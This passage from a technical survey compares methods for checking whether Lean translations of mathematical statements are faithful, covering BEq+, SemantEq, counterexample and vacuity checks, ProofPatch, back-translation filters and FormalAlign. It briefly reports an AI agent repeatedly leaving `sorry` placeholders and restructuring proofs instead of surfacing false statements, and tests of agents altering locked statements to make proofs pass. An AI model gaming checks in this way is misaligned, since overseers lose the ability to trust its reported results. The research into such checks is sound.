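Low recall matters less when comparing systems, and BEq+ scores correlated strongly with human-judged accuracy across 65 combinations of model and method. But a rejection by BEq+ is only weak evidence that a single candidate is unfaithful, because about a fifth of the candidates it rejected on ProofNetVerif were faithful.

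### Why equivalent statements fail

Liu and colleagues examined the 19 equivalent pairs that BEq had missed. In ten of them, a suitable proof existed, but the language model did not find it. One exercise is to prove that a real function f is constant if |f(t) − f(x)| ≤ |t − x|² for all t and x. In one formalization, the conclusion is that there is a c with f = c everywhere, and in the other, it is that f(x) = f(y) for all x and y. The first follows from the second by choosing c = f(0), which takes four lines with the allowed tactics.

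In the other nine, the researchers blame a gap between informal and formal mathematics. One exercise asks for a proof that infinitely many primes are congruent to −1 modulo 6. One formalization asserts that infinitely many members of Mathlib's type of primes satisfy the congruence. The other asserts that the set of prime natural numbers p with `p % 6 = 5` is infinite. A reader sees the same claim in both, but proving them equivalent requires constructing a one-to-one correspondence between the members of the two collections.

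Another of the nine looks like a correct rejection. The exercise is to prove that a ring R in which x³ = x for every x is commutative. One formalization concludes that xy = yx for all x and y, and the other concludes `CommRing R`. When the model tried to derive the first from the second, Lean reported a mismatch between two multiplications. `CommRing R` provides only some commutative ring structure on the elements of R, and its multiplication need not be the original one. Every nonempty set has such a structure (a set with n elements can be given that of the integers modulo n), so the second formalization doesn't need the condition x³ = x. Liu and colleagues treat the mismatch as an imperceptible technicality, but the two statements are not equivalent, and the experts' label was wrong.

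BEq also caught errors that are easy to overlook. In a statement that sin(π/12) is algebraic, one candidate used `pi` instead of Mathlib's `Real.pi`. Lean silently treated `pi` as a variable for an arbitrary real number, and BEq rejected the candidate.

Many apparent misses on ProofNetVerif may have a similar explanation, since its labels record whether a candidate is faithful to the English source, not whether it is equivalent to the reference. Li and colleagues reviewed the 471 pairs labeled faithful in the test data that compiled with their version of Lean. They concluded that 102 of the candidates were not equivalent to their references, most often because one statement contained a claim the other lacked. With the revised labels, BEq+'s recall on this data rises from 48.8% to 61.8%.

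The revision probably makes such metrics look somewhat more accurate than they are. Of the 102 changed labels, 88 were reviewed because the researchers' two programs had failed to establish equivalence. People made all the final decisions, but choosing cases this way is better at finding wrong labels among candidates the programs rejected than among those they accepted.

BEq+ still fails to prove more than a third of the equivalent pairs, and a longer search is unlikely to change that. When Li and colleagues gave their own similar symbolic program 8.9 times as much computing time, it proved at most three more of 407 equivalent pairs. According to them, many of the missed pairs require the prover to construct something new, and the program has no step for doing this. The correspondence between the two collections of primes is one such construction.

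### What the restrictions let through

Poiroux and colleagues describe a typical case in which BEq+ wrongly accepts a candidate. The reference states that if an integer a divides an integer b in the Gaussian integers (the numbers x + yi with x and y integers), then a also divides b in the ordinary integers. The candidate states only that if a divides b, then a divides b.

To derive the reference from this empty statement, BEq+ matches the two conclusions, which are both "a divides b". It then has to prove that if a divides b in the Gaussian integers, a also divides b in the integers. That is the whole exercise, but the simplification tactic can prove it, so the candidate contributes nothing even though the proof formally uses it.

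To look for this weakness systematically, Li and colleagues built 50 non-equivalent pairs from real statements and claims that are easy to prove from the library, then ran BEq+ on them.

| How the two statements differ | Pairs | Accepted by BEq+ |
|---|---|---|
| One has an extra claim | 18 | 18 |
| They are neighboring theorems about the same objects | 14 | 9 |
| One is an unrelated true fact | 14 | 13 |
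| One has contradictory hypotheses | 4 | 4 |

BEq+ accepted 44 of the 50 pairs, including nearly all those with an unrelated fact. It accepted only about 1% of the non-equivalent real candidates in the test data, because most ProofNet exercises are too hard for the closing tactics. The risk of a false acceptance is greatest for easy statements, which fits the lower precision on short references. *AIProver* (2026), which adapts BEq+ for training, describes the same problem, in which BEq+ accepts a special case of an easy theorem as equivalent to the theorem. For example, "3 + 0 = 3" would count as equivalent to "n + 0 = n for every n", because the tactics can prove the general statement without using the special case.

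Poiroux and colleagues have since changed the default settings of BEq+ to prevent related errors. A more general remedy is to check how the proof uses the assumed statement. The tactics don't reliably show this, because a tactic can mention a statement even if the proof doesn't depend on it. Lean turns the tactics into a *proof term*, the object that the kernel checks, which shows where the proof uses each fact.

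*SemantEq*, the relation that Li and colleagues define, specifies in advance which steps such a proof may take. Two statements are equivalent if a chain of steps leads from each to the other, and there are four kinds of step:

- rearranging a statement by pure logic, such as changing the order of hypotheses;
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library;
- changing variables, for example by filling in a value for a universally quantified variable;
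- weakening the statement, for example by dropping part of a conjunction.

One rewriting step turns Candidate 1 into the reference, and one turns the reference into Candidate 1. A weakening step turns the reference into Candidate 2 by dropping the condition a ≠ 1. Turning Candidate 2 into the reference would require adding this condition, and none of the four kinds of step is meant to add content.

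The relation is transitive by definition, because a chain can have any length and can start where another ends. The definition still isn't completely safe, because a rewriting lemma may have hypotheses, and any library proof may satisfy them. The researchers acknowledge that such a lemma can connect any two statements that the library proves equivalent. Their program therefore applies further restrictions. One check repeats the accepted steps without the assumed statement and rejects the proof if the goal can still be proved. On the relabeled test data, the program reached 65.6% recall with no wrong acceptances, compared with 61.8% and ten for BEq+. It also rejected all 50 constructed pairs.

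### Stronger provers

BEq relies on its model being too weak to prove the theorems outright, but current models are much stronger. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol write proofs for 511 pairs, of which they considered 407 equivalent and 104 not. When the prompt allowed any method, the model's proofs compiled in both directions for 45 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. When a second prompt encouraged shortcuts, they did so for 43. A metric that accepted every pair whose proofs compiled in both directions would therefore have accepted about two in five of the non-equivalent pairs.

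The researchers then checked each proof with an auditing program, which accepts a direction only if the proof term contains only the four kinds of step, apart from some exceptions that it records.

| Method | Equivalent pairs accepted (of 407) | Other pairs accepted (of 104) |
|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 245 (60.2%) | 2 |
| SemantEq's own search | 266 (65.4%) | 0 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, any method allowed, with audit | 322 (79.1%) | 0 |
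| GPT 5.6 Sol, asked for faithful proofs, with audit | 330 (81.1%) | 0 |

With the audit, a stronger prover raises recall substantially. In the best setting, the model still missed 77 equivalent pairs. For 57 of them, it wrote proofs that compiled in both directions, but the auditor rejected at least one of the two.

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they appear. People labeled most of the 104 pairs "not equivalent" in reviews done after the auditor had failed to certify both directions. A pair that the auditor wrongly accepted was less likely to get such a review, so the test was unlikely to reveal such errors. A fairer test would run GPT 5.6 Sol and the auditor on the more than 800 test pairs that ProofNetVerif originally labeled unfaithful, none of which SemantEq's own search accepted.

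### Comparing candidates without a reference

Equivalence proofs can also compare candidates with one another. *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024), by Zenan Li, Yifan Wu and colleagues, uses them to choose among several translations of the same source. It groups logically equivalent translations using automated theorem provers in Isabelle, then picks one from the largest group. The idea is that correct translations agree with one another, while incorrect ones differ in their errors.

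But wrong translations can also end up in the same group. If the provers can prove a tautology, a vacuous statement and a version like Candidate 2, all three are equivalent and are grouped together. A weak prover avoids this but may split the correct translations into several groups, because its equivalence results are not transitive.

Poiroux and colleagues rebuilt the method in Lean with BEq+ as the equivalence test. It selected translations no better than Self-BLEU or picking the most frequent text. It was also much slower, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. Fifty translations form 1,225 pairs, so the researchers stopped at 50, although they tested the simpler methods with up to 1,000.

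Zhang and colleagues used BEq to check their own evaluation, which had no reference statements. As references, they used 40 of their agent's translations that two language-model judges had accepted and an expert had confirmed. The agent had also translated the same sources with seven other combinations of tools, and the judges had accepted 183 of these translations. BEq proved 113 of the 183 (61.7%) equivalent to the corresponding reference. `exact?` proved 105 of these, and the 20-billion-parameter model proved the other eight.

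In 46 of the 183 pairs, the two translations were the same after normalization, so BEq was bound to succeed. It also certified 67 of the 137 pairs that differed. These 67 are the useful result, because each extends the expert's approval to a translation the expert had not scored. The other 70 pairs remain undecided. BEq found 70% of the equivalent pairs on ProofNet, so its 62% success rate across all 183 pairs is roughly what one would expect if nearly all the accepted translations were equivalent to the confirmed ones. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.9% to 73.3%, so a fair number may not be equivalent.

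### Equivalence as a training reward

A system trained by reinforcement learning produces many candidates for each source, and an equivalence test can score them automatically. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), which describes a model trained to translate problems into Lean, defines a correct translation as one equivalent to a human-written reference. It tests equivalence with the strictest form of BEq, which uses only `exact?`, to balance accuracy and efficiency.

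At BEq_L's recall on ProofNetVerif, a reward this strict would be zero for 69% of faithful candidates. Most rewarded candidates would resemble the reference, so the system will probably learn the references' style along with their meaning.

*AIProver* uses the tactics of BEq+ unchanged but records the two directions of implication separately. It gives 0.5 instead of 0 to a candidate that is provably weaker or stronger than the reference. The training method compares the rewards of several candidates for the same source, so it cannot learn to prefer a near miss to an unrelated statement if both get 0.

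Partial credit makes the logical problem worse, because a candidate now needs only one direction of the equivalence to be proved. Candidate 2 follows from the reference and would earn 0.5. The statement `True` follows from everything, so it would also earn 0.5 unless the program first checks whether its tactics can prove the candidate without the reference. That check would catch Candidate 2 as well, since a = 1 proves it in one line. But it would also withhold credit from faithful translations of easy theorems, which the tactics can also prove without the reference.

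## Formal checks that need no reference statement

Lean can also reveal problems in a candidate without a reference statement. A program can try to prove that the candidate is false or trivially true, that its hypotheses contradict one another, or that it stays true when a hypothesis is removed. These checks use the formal statement and sometimes its proof, but not the source.

The table applies them to Candidate 2, which assumes, as hypothesis h, that G has an even number of elements but concludes only that some a equals its own inverse.

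| Check | What the program tries to prove | Result for Candidate 2 | Innocent explanation for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | `False`, from the hypotheses | no proof, because a group with two elements satisfies them | the source denies that something exists |
| Falsity | the negation of the whole statement | no proof, because Candidate 2 is true | the source is false |
| Triviality | the statement, with simple tactics | a = 1 proves it | the source is easy |
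| Unused hypothesis | the statement without one hypothesis | a = 1 still proves it | the source has a redundant hypothesis |

If the program finds the element 1, the last two checks flag Candidate 2. The proof uses neither evenness nor finiteness:

```lean
theorem candidate_2_without_h {G : Type*} [Group G] :
    ∃ a : G, a = a⁻¹ := ⟨1, by simp⟩
```

The reference statement, by contrast, becomes false without h, since a group with three elements has no a ≠ 1 that equals its inverse. The unused-hypothesis check can therefore distinguish Candidate 2 from a correct translation. It doesn't prove that Candidate 2 is unfaithful, because a textbook could ask for this easy fact and include the unnecessary assumption of evenness. Someone still has to read the source and notice that a ≠ 1 is missing from the candidate.

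### Contradictory hypotheses

To look for a contradiction, a program keeps the hypotheses, replaces the conclusion with `False` and searches for a proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* lists a suitable example from FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems. A sequence satisfies Σ a_d = 2ⁿ for every positive n, where d runs over the divisors of n, and the task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version omits "positive". Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so for n = 0 the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1:

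```lean
example (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) : False := by
  have h0 := ha 0
  simp at h0
```

The Lean version is therefore vacuous. But sometimes the source requires a proof of `False`. For example, a faithful translation of "no positive integers a and b satisfy a² = 2b²" can take a² = 2b² as a hypothesis and conclude `False`.

Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that a theorem's hypotheses are consistent; establishing it requires constructing an object that satisfies them. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a Lean formalization in geometry whose main theorems take results from the literature as hypotheses. If one of these results is false as formalized, the theorems hold vacuously. The researchers had a GPT-6 Astra agent attack the code for several hours. It found wrong claims in two of the literature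 sources, although turning them into a formal contradiction would have been difficult. Constructing known examples of the geometric objects in Lean would rule out empty definitions, but the researchers have not done this.

### False statements

A counterexample or a proof of the negation shows that a candidate is false. The negation has to cover the whole statement, including its variables and hypotheses, as the prover's instructions in *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) specify. For example, "n² = n for every natural number n" is false because it fails when n = 2. A program that negated only the conclusion would have to prove that n² ≠ n for every n, which fails when n = 0. If the hypotheses contradict one another, a prover can derive both the conclusion and its negation from them, even though the original statement is vacuously true.

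The same instructions forbid the model from treating a failed proof attempt as evidence that a statement is false. But in *AI4SLT* (2026), a formalization of statistical learning theory, three statements that an AI agent repeatedly failed to prove were false. The agent had missed the errors in several rounds of its own review, and it kept leaving `sorry` in the proofs and restructuring them until a person constructed counterexamples.

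Only a small share of automated checkers' findings come with proofs of this kind. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* ran a set of checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems including duplicates. Of the 4,833 findings, 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong. Most of the others were warnings, for example about a division whose denominator the checker could not prove nonzero.

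Even when a counterexample is certain, it doesn't show whether the mistake is in the translation or the original statement, because a faithful translation of a false textbook statement, such as the one about Hausdorff spaces, is also false.

### Trivial statements and unused hypotheses

The crudest triviality check looks for suspicious text. In *Lean-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) searched translations of exercises from a graduate algebra textbook for eleven patterns, including the conclusion `True`, a hypothesis `h : True`, a definition whose body is `True`, and conclusions such as "there is an x with x = x" or "P or not P". For five models, between 0.6% and 4.6% of the declarations matched at least one pattern. The rate for GPT-5 was 1.9%, whereas a language-model judge rated 54.9% of GPT-5's files as less than fully faithful. The judge was not calibrated against experts, but the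 difference is too large for the judge's errors to explain fully. Candidate 2 matches none of the eleven patterns, because a = a⁻¹ does not have the form x = x.

Running simple tactics catches more errors, but it also flags true theorems that are simply easy. An easy proof is stronger evidence of an error when the source problem should be hard. A one-line proof of a first-week exercise means little. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that Harmonic's system Aristotle solved a formal version of Erdős problem 124 with a trivial proof. The proof was trivial because a previously unnoticed error had made the formal version weaker than the problem Erdős intended.

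Removing a hypothesis is a more specific test because a flag shows which part of the statement to reread. A simpler variant requires no proof and checks for variables that the statement introduces but never uses. It would flag the unused loop γ in the translation about logarithms of analytic functions.

### ProofPatch

Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, compared this kind of evidence with human labels. Their tool works on the statement as the kernel sees it, after Lean has expanded notation and filled in implicit arguments, and it verifies that this is the statement it displays to the reviewer. It runs three kinds of checks automatically:

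- It searches for a counterexample to the statement as written.
- It replaces the conclusion with `False`.
- It removes each hypothesis in turn.

For each resulting statement, the tool reruns the original proof, tries nine automatic provers, attempts to prove the negation with the tactic `decide`, and tests random values. For example, when the tool removes the hypothesis m ≤ n from the theorem that (n − m) + m = n for natural numbers, random testing finds the counterexample n = 0 and m = 1, where the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. If the original proof fails but the tool finds no counterexample, it doesn't classify the hypothesis as necessary, because a different proof might work without it.

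*Strict* evidence is a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses. *Broad* evidence also includes hypotheses that can be removed. The test data were 1,527 compiling statements from three sources. The graduate-level statements come from the human audit by Zhang and colleagues. They counted as faithful if their mean score was at least 8 and unfaithful if it was at most 5, which leaves out the most disputed translations.

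| Source | Statements | Strict: flagged | unfaithful | Broad: flagged | unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNetVerif | 1,321 | 43 | 41 (95.3%) | 69 | 64 (92.8%) |
| Graduate level | 149 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 8 | 7 (87.5%) |
| Synthetic | 57 | 3 | 3 (100%) | 8 | 4 (50.0%) |
| All | 1,527 | 47 | 45 (95.7%) | 85 | 75 (88.2%) |

Strict evidence is nearly always right, and eight of the ten errors from broad evidence involve redundant hypotheses in faithful statements. But broad evidence has a recall of only 8.1%, and strict evidence about 5%. Roughly 850 unfaithful statements received no flag of either kind. A user who accepted every unflagged statement and rejected the rest would be right 43.9% of the time, less often than a user who rejected everything.

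Che and colleagues describe the unflagged errors as true, consistent statements about the wrong thing, such as those with an unintended domain. Others may be false statements whose counterexamples are hard to generate. Random testing works well for numbers, but disproving the matrix-group translation requires a set of matrices closed under products and inverses, in this case {0}.

Both apparent errors of strict evidence are translations of exercise 3.10 from Ireland and Rosen's number theory textbook. The exercise is to show that n divides (n − 1)! if n is not prime, except when n = 4. The translations make n a natural number, so they also cover n = 0, which is not prime. Lean evaluates 0 − 1 as 0, so (n − 1)! is 0! = 1, which 0 does not divide. The formal statements are therefore false, but ProofNetVerif, whose reference statement excludes n = 0, labels them faithful. Whether that label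 is wrong depends on the rule for degenerate cases. The textbook plainly means positive integers, so a lenient reviewer can treat n ≠ 0 as understood, but a prover cannot prove the theorem without that condition.

The researchers also asked the language model Qwen3.5-122B whether each statement was faithful. Its accuracy was 84.5% on the 1,487 statements for which it gave a usable verdict, and 84.0% with the formal evidence in its prompt. The evidence made little difference because the model already rejected 40 of the 47 statements that strict evidence flags. Of the other seven, five were labeled unfaithful and two were the translations of exercise 3.10. Rejecting every statement that strict evidence flags changes these seven verdicts and raises accuracy to 84.7%.

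Formal evidence may be more useful on harder material, where the model was much less reliable. The model rejected 78 of 143 graduate-level statements, but only 40 of the 78 were unfaithful. Broad evidence flagged eight statements, seven of which were unfaithful, but eight is too few for a firm comparison.

A correct review can also become outdated, because changing a definition can change the meaning of every statement that uses it. ProofPatch therefore stores fingerprints of the reviewed statement and of the definitions it depends on. In a simulation on 229 pairs of consecutive Mathlib revisions, it sent 118 of 12,898 reviews back to the reviewer. Comparing only the text of the statements would have missed 78 of these. The tool can also lock a reviewed statement against edits. In 344 runs where a language-model agent tried to complete proofs, the tool accepted no file in which the agent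 had changed a locked statement or left a `sorry`.

### Numerical and vacuity checks

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, combine formal and numerical checks with language-model judges. They developed the method while translating the NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work on functions such as the gamma function, into a Lean library called FLMF. The method accepts a statement only if it passes all three parts:

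1. In the *semantic check*, GPT-5.5 compares the source with the Lean code. Gemini 3.1 Pro also translates the code back into English without seeing the source, and GPT-5.5 compares the result with the source.
2. The *numerical check* converts the Lean statement into calculations in mpmath, a Python library for high-precision arithmetic, and compares the two sides of a formula at sample points. It can't handle most definitions, limits or infinite sums. It also misses a domain that is too small, since the formula is still correct at every point it samples.
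3. The *vacuity check* tries trivial proofs with tactics such as `rfl` and `simp`. If a finished proof exists, the program also replaces the conclusion with a meaningless proposition, `VacQ`, and reruns the proof. A proof that still works never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict one another.

The vacuity check caught an error in a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z), a function of a complex variable. The source lists the zeros with positive real and imaginary parts in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version lists them in order of increasing real part. No such list exists, because there are zeros with arbitrarily small positive real parts, so no zero can come first. The hypotheses are therefore contradictory. The semantic check and all the competing methods accepted the statement.

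The main measure is the share of accepted statements that are labeled incorrect, which is 100% minus precision.

| Dataset | Full method: incorrect among accepted | correct statements flagged | GPT-5.5 alone: incorrect among accepted | correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLMF | 5 of 105 (4.8%) | 45.1% | 28 of 178 (15.7%) | 17.6% |
| ProofNet | 14 of 153 (9.2%) | 14.7% | 26 of 176 (14.8%) | 8.0% |
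| Zhang and colleagues | 3 of 154 (1.9%) | 38.4% | 10 of 227 (4.4%) | 11.4% |

The full method accepts fewer incorrect statements on every dataset, but it also flags many more correct ones. The labels limit what the comparison shows. FLMF's 289 incorrect statements include 76 that the numerical or vacuity check originally found, which favors the method. The labels for Zhang and colleagues' data are GPT-5.2 scores, not human judgments.

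The model-based semantic check also finds most of the errors. It flagged 183 of the incorrect ProofNet statements, and the other two checks added three. On the data from Zhang and colleagues, it flagged 101, and the other two added one. The vacuity check had no finished proofs to work with on these datasets, so it could only look for trivial proofs. On FLMF, it caught none of the 20 statements into which the researchers had inserted impossible hypotheses, while the back-translation caught all 20.

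The numerical check is better at finding false sources. On the data from Zhang and colleagues, it flagged 41 statements labeled correct, and expert review found a real defect in every one. The experts counted 37 defects in the sources and only eight in the translations. One source asserts that if a function f is analytic on a neighborhood of the closed unit disk and f(0) ≠ 0, a single constant C satisfies

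|1 − Σ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0)zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹, with k running from 0 to m,

for all m and all |z| ≤ 1. For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the sum is 1 + z, so the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails for small z ≠ 0. The Lean version copies the claim accurately. The language-model judges accepted it, and they were right, because they had to judge whether the translation was faithful, not whether the theorem was true.

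The method makes two parts of the judgment mechanical by evaluating a formula at chosen points and rerunning a proof with a different conclusion. The semantic check still relies on models to judge whether the Lean statement expresses the source's claim. The numerical check also depends on matching each Lean function with the right Python function, and matching errors caused four false alarms on a dataset of research-level statements. Preparing the calculations apparently requires a model too, since Mei and Douglas report 3,961 API calls for the numerical check on 1,539 statements and none for the vacuity check. For each flag, an expert has to determine whether the translation is wrong, the source is wrong, or the alarm is false.

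## Back-translation and trained alignment scores

*Back-translation* means having a model translate the candidate back into natural language, then comparing the result with the source. Mei and Douglas use it in their semantic check. Comparing two English texts is easier than comparing English with Lean. Trained alignment scores skip the back-translation. A model reads the source and the candidate and scores how well they match.

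### Comparing the two English texts

The cheapest comparison uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Treating the lists as vectors x and y, researchers usually measure their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

In *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) compute this with BERT and combine it with the equivalence groups described earlier. One of their problems is to show that 0.666… times 6 is 4. A prover can show that "4 = 4" is equivalent to a correct translation, but the back-translation of "4 = 4" leaves out the original problem.

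*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) trains one model to translate English into Lean and uses a second, frozen model to translate the Lean back. The first model's reward is the cosine similarity between the source and the back-translation, so it learns to write whatever the second can turn back into the source. Candidate 3 does not compile, because `Group.HasEvenOrder` does not exist, but it would still get a high reward on similarity alone.

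A second approach is *natural language inference*, deciding whether one text follows from another. The test has to run in both directions. A literal back-translation of Candidate 2 is "every finite group of even order has an element that equals its own inverse". This follows from the source, but the source doesn't follow from it unless one proves the theorem from scratch. Embeddings are less suited to this case because the two sentences differ only in the words "other than 1". "Every finite group of even order contains an involution" is a correct paraphrase of the source, but it may well get a lower similarity score than the back-translation.

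The third approach is to ask a language model whether the back-translation matches the original problem. *Lean Workbook* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did this with Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which was told to judge the two the same or different and to count any differing statement as a difference.

### The filters of Lean Workbook and FormalMATH

Lean Workbook is a collection of problems from an online contest forum. Ying and colleagues trained one model to translate from natural language to Lean and back, and improved it over six rounds by adding 341 problems that people had corrected or approved. The final model translated 327,870 problems. Of these translations, 205,079 compiled, and 57,231 of those also passed the back-translation check.

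*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used several models as judges, including o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge back-translated the Lean statement and compared the result with the problem. The pipeline kept a statement only if every judge accepted it. A prover then tried to prove the negation of each remaining statement, and twelve experts at the level of olympiad medalists read those it did not disprove. In the table, "left" is the share of all statements that remain after a step, and "removed" is the share of statements entering a step that are eliminated there.

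| Step | Lean Workbook: left | removed | FormalMATH: left | removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 62.5% | 37.5% | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| Back-translation | 17.5% | 72.1% | 31.7% | 65.7% |
| Disproof | – | – | 30.1% | 5.0% |
| Expert review | – | – | 21.7% | 27.9% |

(Yu and colleagues print 32.7% for the second step, but their other figures imply 31.7%.)

Back-translation removed far more translations than any other step in both projects. Neither project reports how many of the rejected translations were faithful, so the number wrongly removed is unknown. If half of Lean Workbook's compiling translations were faithful, the filter discarded nearly half of the faithful ones. The judges unanimously accepted about 30% of the high-school competition problems but only 4.63% of HardMath, a set of undergraduate-level problems.

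The experts provide better evidence about the translations that passed. They kept 72.1% of those in FormalMATH, at a cost of $6.89 per statement. Ying and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.5% for Lean Workbook, but they base this on only 95 statements, which they checked themselves. They sampled by topic and weighted the results by topic size, so 30 statements about inequalities, algebra and number theory account for 88% of the weight. One more mistake among the ten inequalities would have lowered the figure by 3.6 points.

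When Ying and colleagues trained their model further on Lean Workbook, the filter's output, the number of translations that passed the filter rose from 57,231 to 82,893. But human reviewers found that the new set had more mistakes in number theory, especially in problems about primes and about largest or smallest values.

As with BEq@k, repeated attempts raise the risk of a wrong acceptance. The pipeline in *FMC* (2025) adds the result of a failed back-translation check to a revised prompt and tries again. *Herald* reports that its translation model reaches 96.7% accuracy on miniF2F's test problems with 128 attempts per problem, and *FormalRx* says this evaluation uses an inference test on back-translations. If such a test wrongly accepted 1% of unfaithful candidates, the rate used as an example for BEq@8, it would accept at least one of 128 independent unfaithful candidates about 72% of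 the time. Real candidates repeat one another's errors, so the true risk is probably lower.

### Errors that disappear and errors that appear

*FormalRx* warns that back-translation can hide a mistake, making a wrong formal statement appear consistent with its source. It says this leads to low recall, meaning that only a small share of errors is caught, but it doesn't measure how often back-translation hides mistakes.

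One cause is that the back-translator restores what is missing from the formal statement. A model that reads Candidate 2 may recognize the familiar exercise and write "an element other than the identity that is its own inverse". The back-translation then matches the source, even though the Lean statement still lacks `a ≠ 1`.

A literal back-translation can also hide an error. The faulty matrix-group statement reads "a nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses", which closely matches the textbook. The mistake comes from Mathlib's definition of the inverse of a singular matrix, which the English word "inverse" doesn't convey. Li, Wu and colleagues mention that Isabelle's two power operations, `powr` and `^`, both translate to "power", and give this as a reason why translating into English is easier than translating into Isabelle. It also means that the comparison can't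 detect a wrong choice between the two operations.

Back-translation errors can also make the filter reject faithful candidates. Given the correct reference for the group statement, a careless back-translator could omit the condition a ≠ 1 and write "contains an element that is its own inverse". The two English texts would then differ in meaning, and the filter would reject the candidate. Li, Wu and colleagues concede that their score includes errors from both translations, but they expect the second to contribute little.

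The choice of back-translator affects these risks. Ying and colleagues used the same model in both directions, so if it misunderstands a piece of Lean notation, it can repeat the mistake when translating back, and the result will match the original even though the Lean statement is wrong. In FormalMATH, each judge back-translated and compared in one chain of reasoning, probably with access to the original problem. Hiding the source, as Mei and Douglas did, prevents the model from copying it, but the model can still recognize a well-known theorem.

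An olympiad problem that Ying and colleagues print among their successes shows how hard a surviving error can be to notice. A society has 1,978 members from six countries, numbered from 1 to 1978. The task is to prove that some member's number is the sum of the numbers of two compatriots, who may be the same person. The Lean version counts from 0, so the member with index i has number i + 1. For member j's number to be the sum of the numbers of members i and k, the condition should be j = i + k + 1, but the translation has i + k = j + 1. This holds for every j if i = 1 and k = j, so proving the formal statement takes little more than finding a compatriot of member number 2. A reader who expects an adjustment for counting from 0 can easily mistake the "+ 1" for a correct one.

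FormalMATH's extra steps can fail too. They missed the vacuous problem about sums over divisors from the previous section. The disproof step could not catch it because a vacuous statement is true.

### FormalAlign

*FormalAlign* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) trained the language model Mistral-7B on pairs of English and Lean statements derived from Mathlib. The model learned two tasks at once. The first was translation, in which it predicted each token of the Lean statement from the English statement and the preceding Lean tokens. A cross-entropy loss penalized it for giving the correct token a low probability.

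The second task concerns the model's *hidden states*, the vectors it computes internally as it reads. Let uᵢ be the vector at the end of source i, and vᵢ the vector at the end of its Lean translation, which the model reads after the source. For a batch of N pairs, the *contrastive loss* is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) ],

where the constant τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. The loss is small when each source is closer to its own translation than to the others in the batch. The misaligned training examples are thus correct Lean statements that belong to other sources, and the model sees no near misses.

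To score a candidate with n tokens f₁, …, fₙ, the program computes

certainty = exp( (1/n) Σⱼ log P(fⱼ | source, f₁, …, fⱼ₋₁) ),

similarity = cos(u, v),

score = (certainty + similarity) / 2.

Certainty is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate's tokens. In one example, 7 ligs equal 4 lags, 9 lags equal 20 lugs, and the task is to show that 80 lugs equal 63 ligs. The candidate's conclusion is 80c = 63 instead of 63a = 80c, where a is the value of a lig and c is the value of a lug. Its similarity is 0.94 but its certainty is only 0.25, so its score is 0.59, below the cut-off of 0.7. The same candidate has a BLEU score of 0.90.

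As with tree similarity, a single error lowers the score less in a long statement. Suppose the model gives 99 of a candidate's 100 tokens a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.001. The error lowers certainty from 0.90 to 0.84, and the final score by only 0.03 if the similarity stays the same. Faithful but unusual Lean can lose more, because many of its tokens have low probability. In Candidate 2, the main unlikely token is an `=` where the model gives `≠` a higher probability, whereas Candidate 1 spells out evenness in several less likely tokens.

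### Results against GPT-4

For every correct pair in their test data, Lu and colleagues made 21 misaligned ones. In the *selection* test, the metric has to pick the correct statement out of the 22. Random guessing succeeds 4.5% of the time. A 2023 version of GPT-4 gave each statement a yes or no, with ties broken at random. The FormL4 test sets, like the training data, come from Mathlib.

| Test data | GPT-4: selection | precision | recall | FormalAlign: selection | precision | recall |
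|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormL4, basic | 90.2% | 42.7% | 88.2% | 99.2% | 93.7% | 86.4% |
| FormL4, random | 91.9% | 45.7% | 90.0% | 85.9% | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| miniF2F, validation | 67.2% | 59.9% | 89.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% | 60.7% |
| miniF2F, test | 70.8% | 62.5% | 92.9% | 64.6% | 66.7% | 63.4% |

The abstract claims that FormalAlign beats GPT-4 on miniF2F's validation problems, but it uses a lower figure for GPT-4 than the one in this table. In the table, GPT-4 selects better on three of the four sets. FormalAlign's clear advantage is its precision on Mathlib material, where it wrongly accepts far fewer statements than GPT-4 does. On competition problems, its precision is 4 to 9 points higher than GPT-4's, but its recall is about 29 points lower.

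Most of the score's accuracy comes from certainty. On the basic set, certainty alone selects the correct statement 99.0% of the time and similarity alone 45.3%. On miniF2F's validation problems, certainty alone is right 53.7% of the time and similarity alone 20.5%, but their average is right 66.4% of the time, so similarity adds information that certainty lacks.

Lu and colleagues also compared FormalAlign with human experts on 80 items. The experts agreed with the intended labels 79.6% of the time on average, and FormalAlign agreed 65.0% of the time. Each expert took about three hours, while FormalAlign took less than two minutes.

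### Artificially damaged statements

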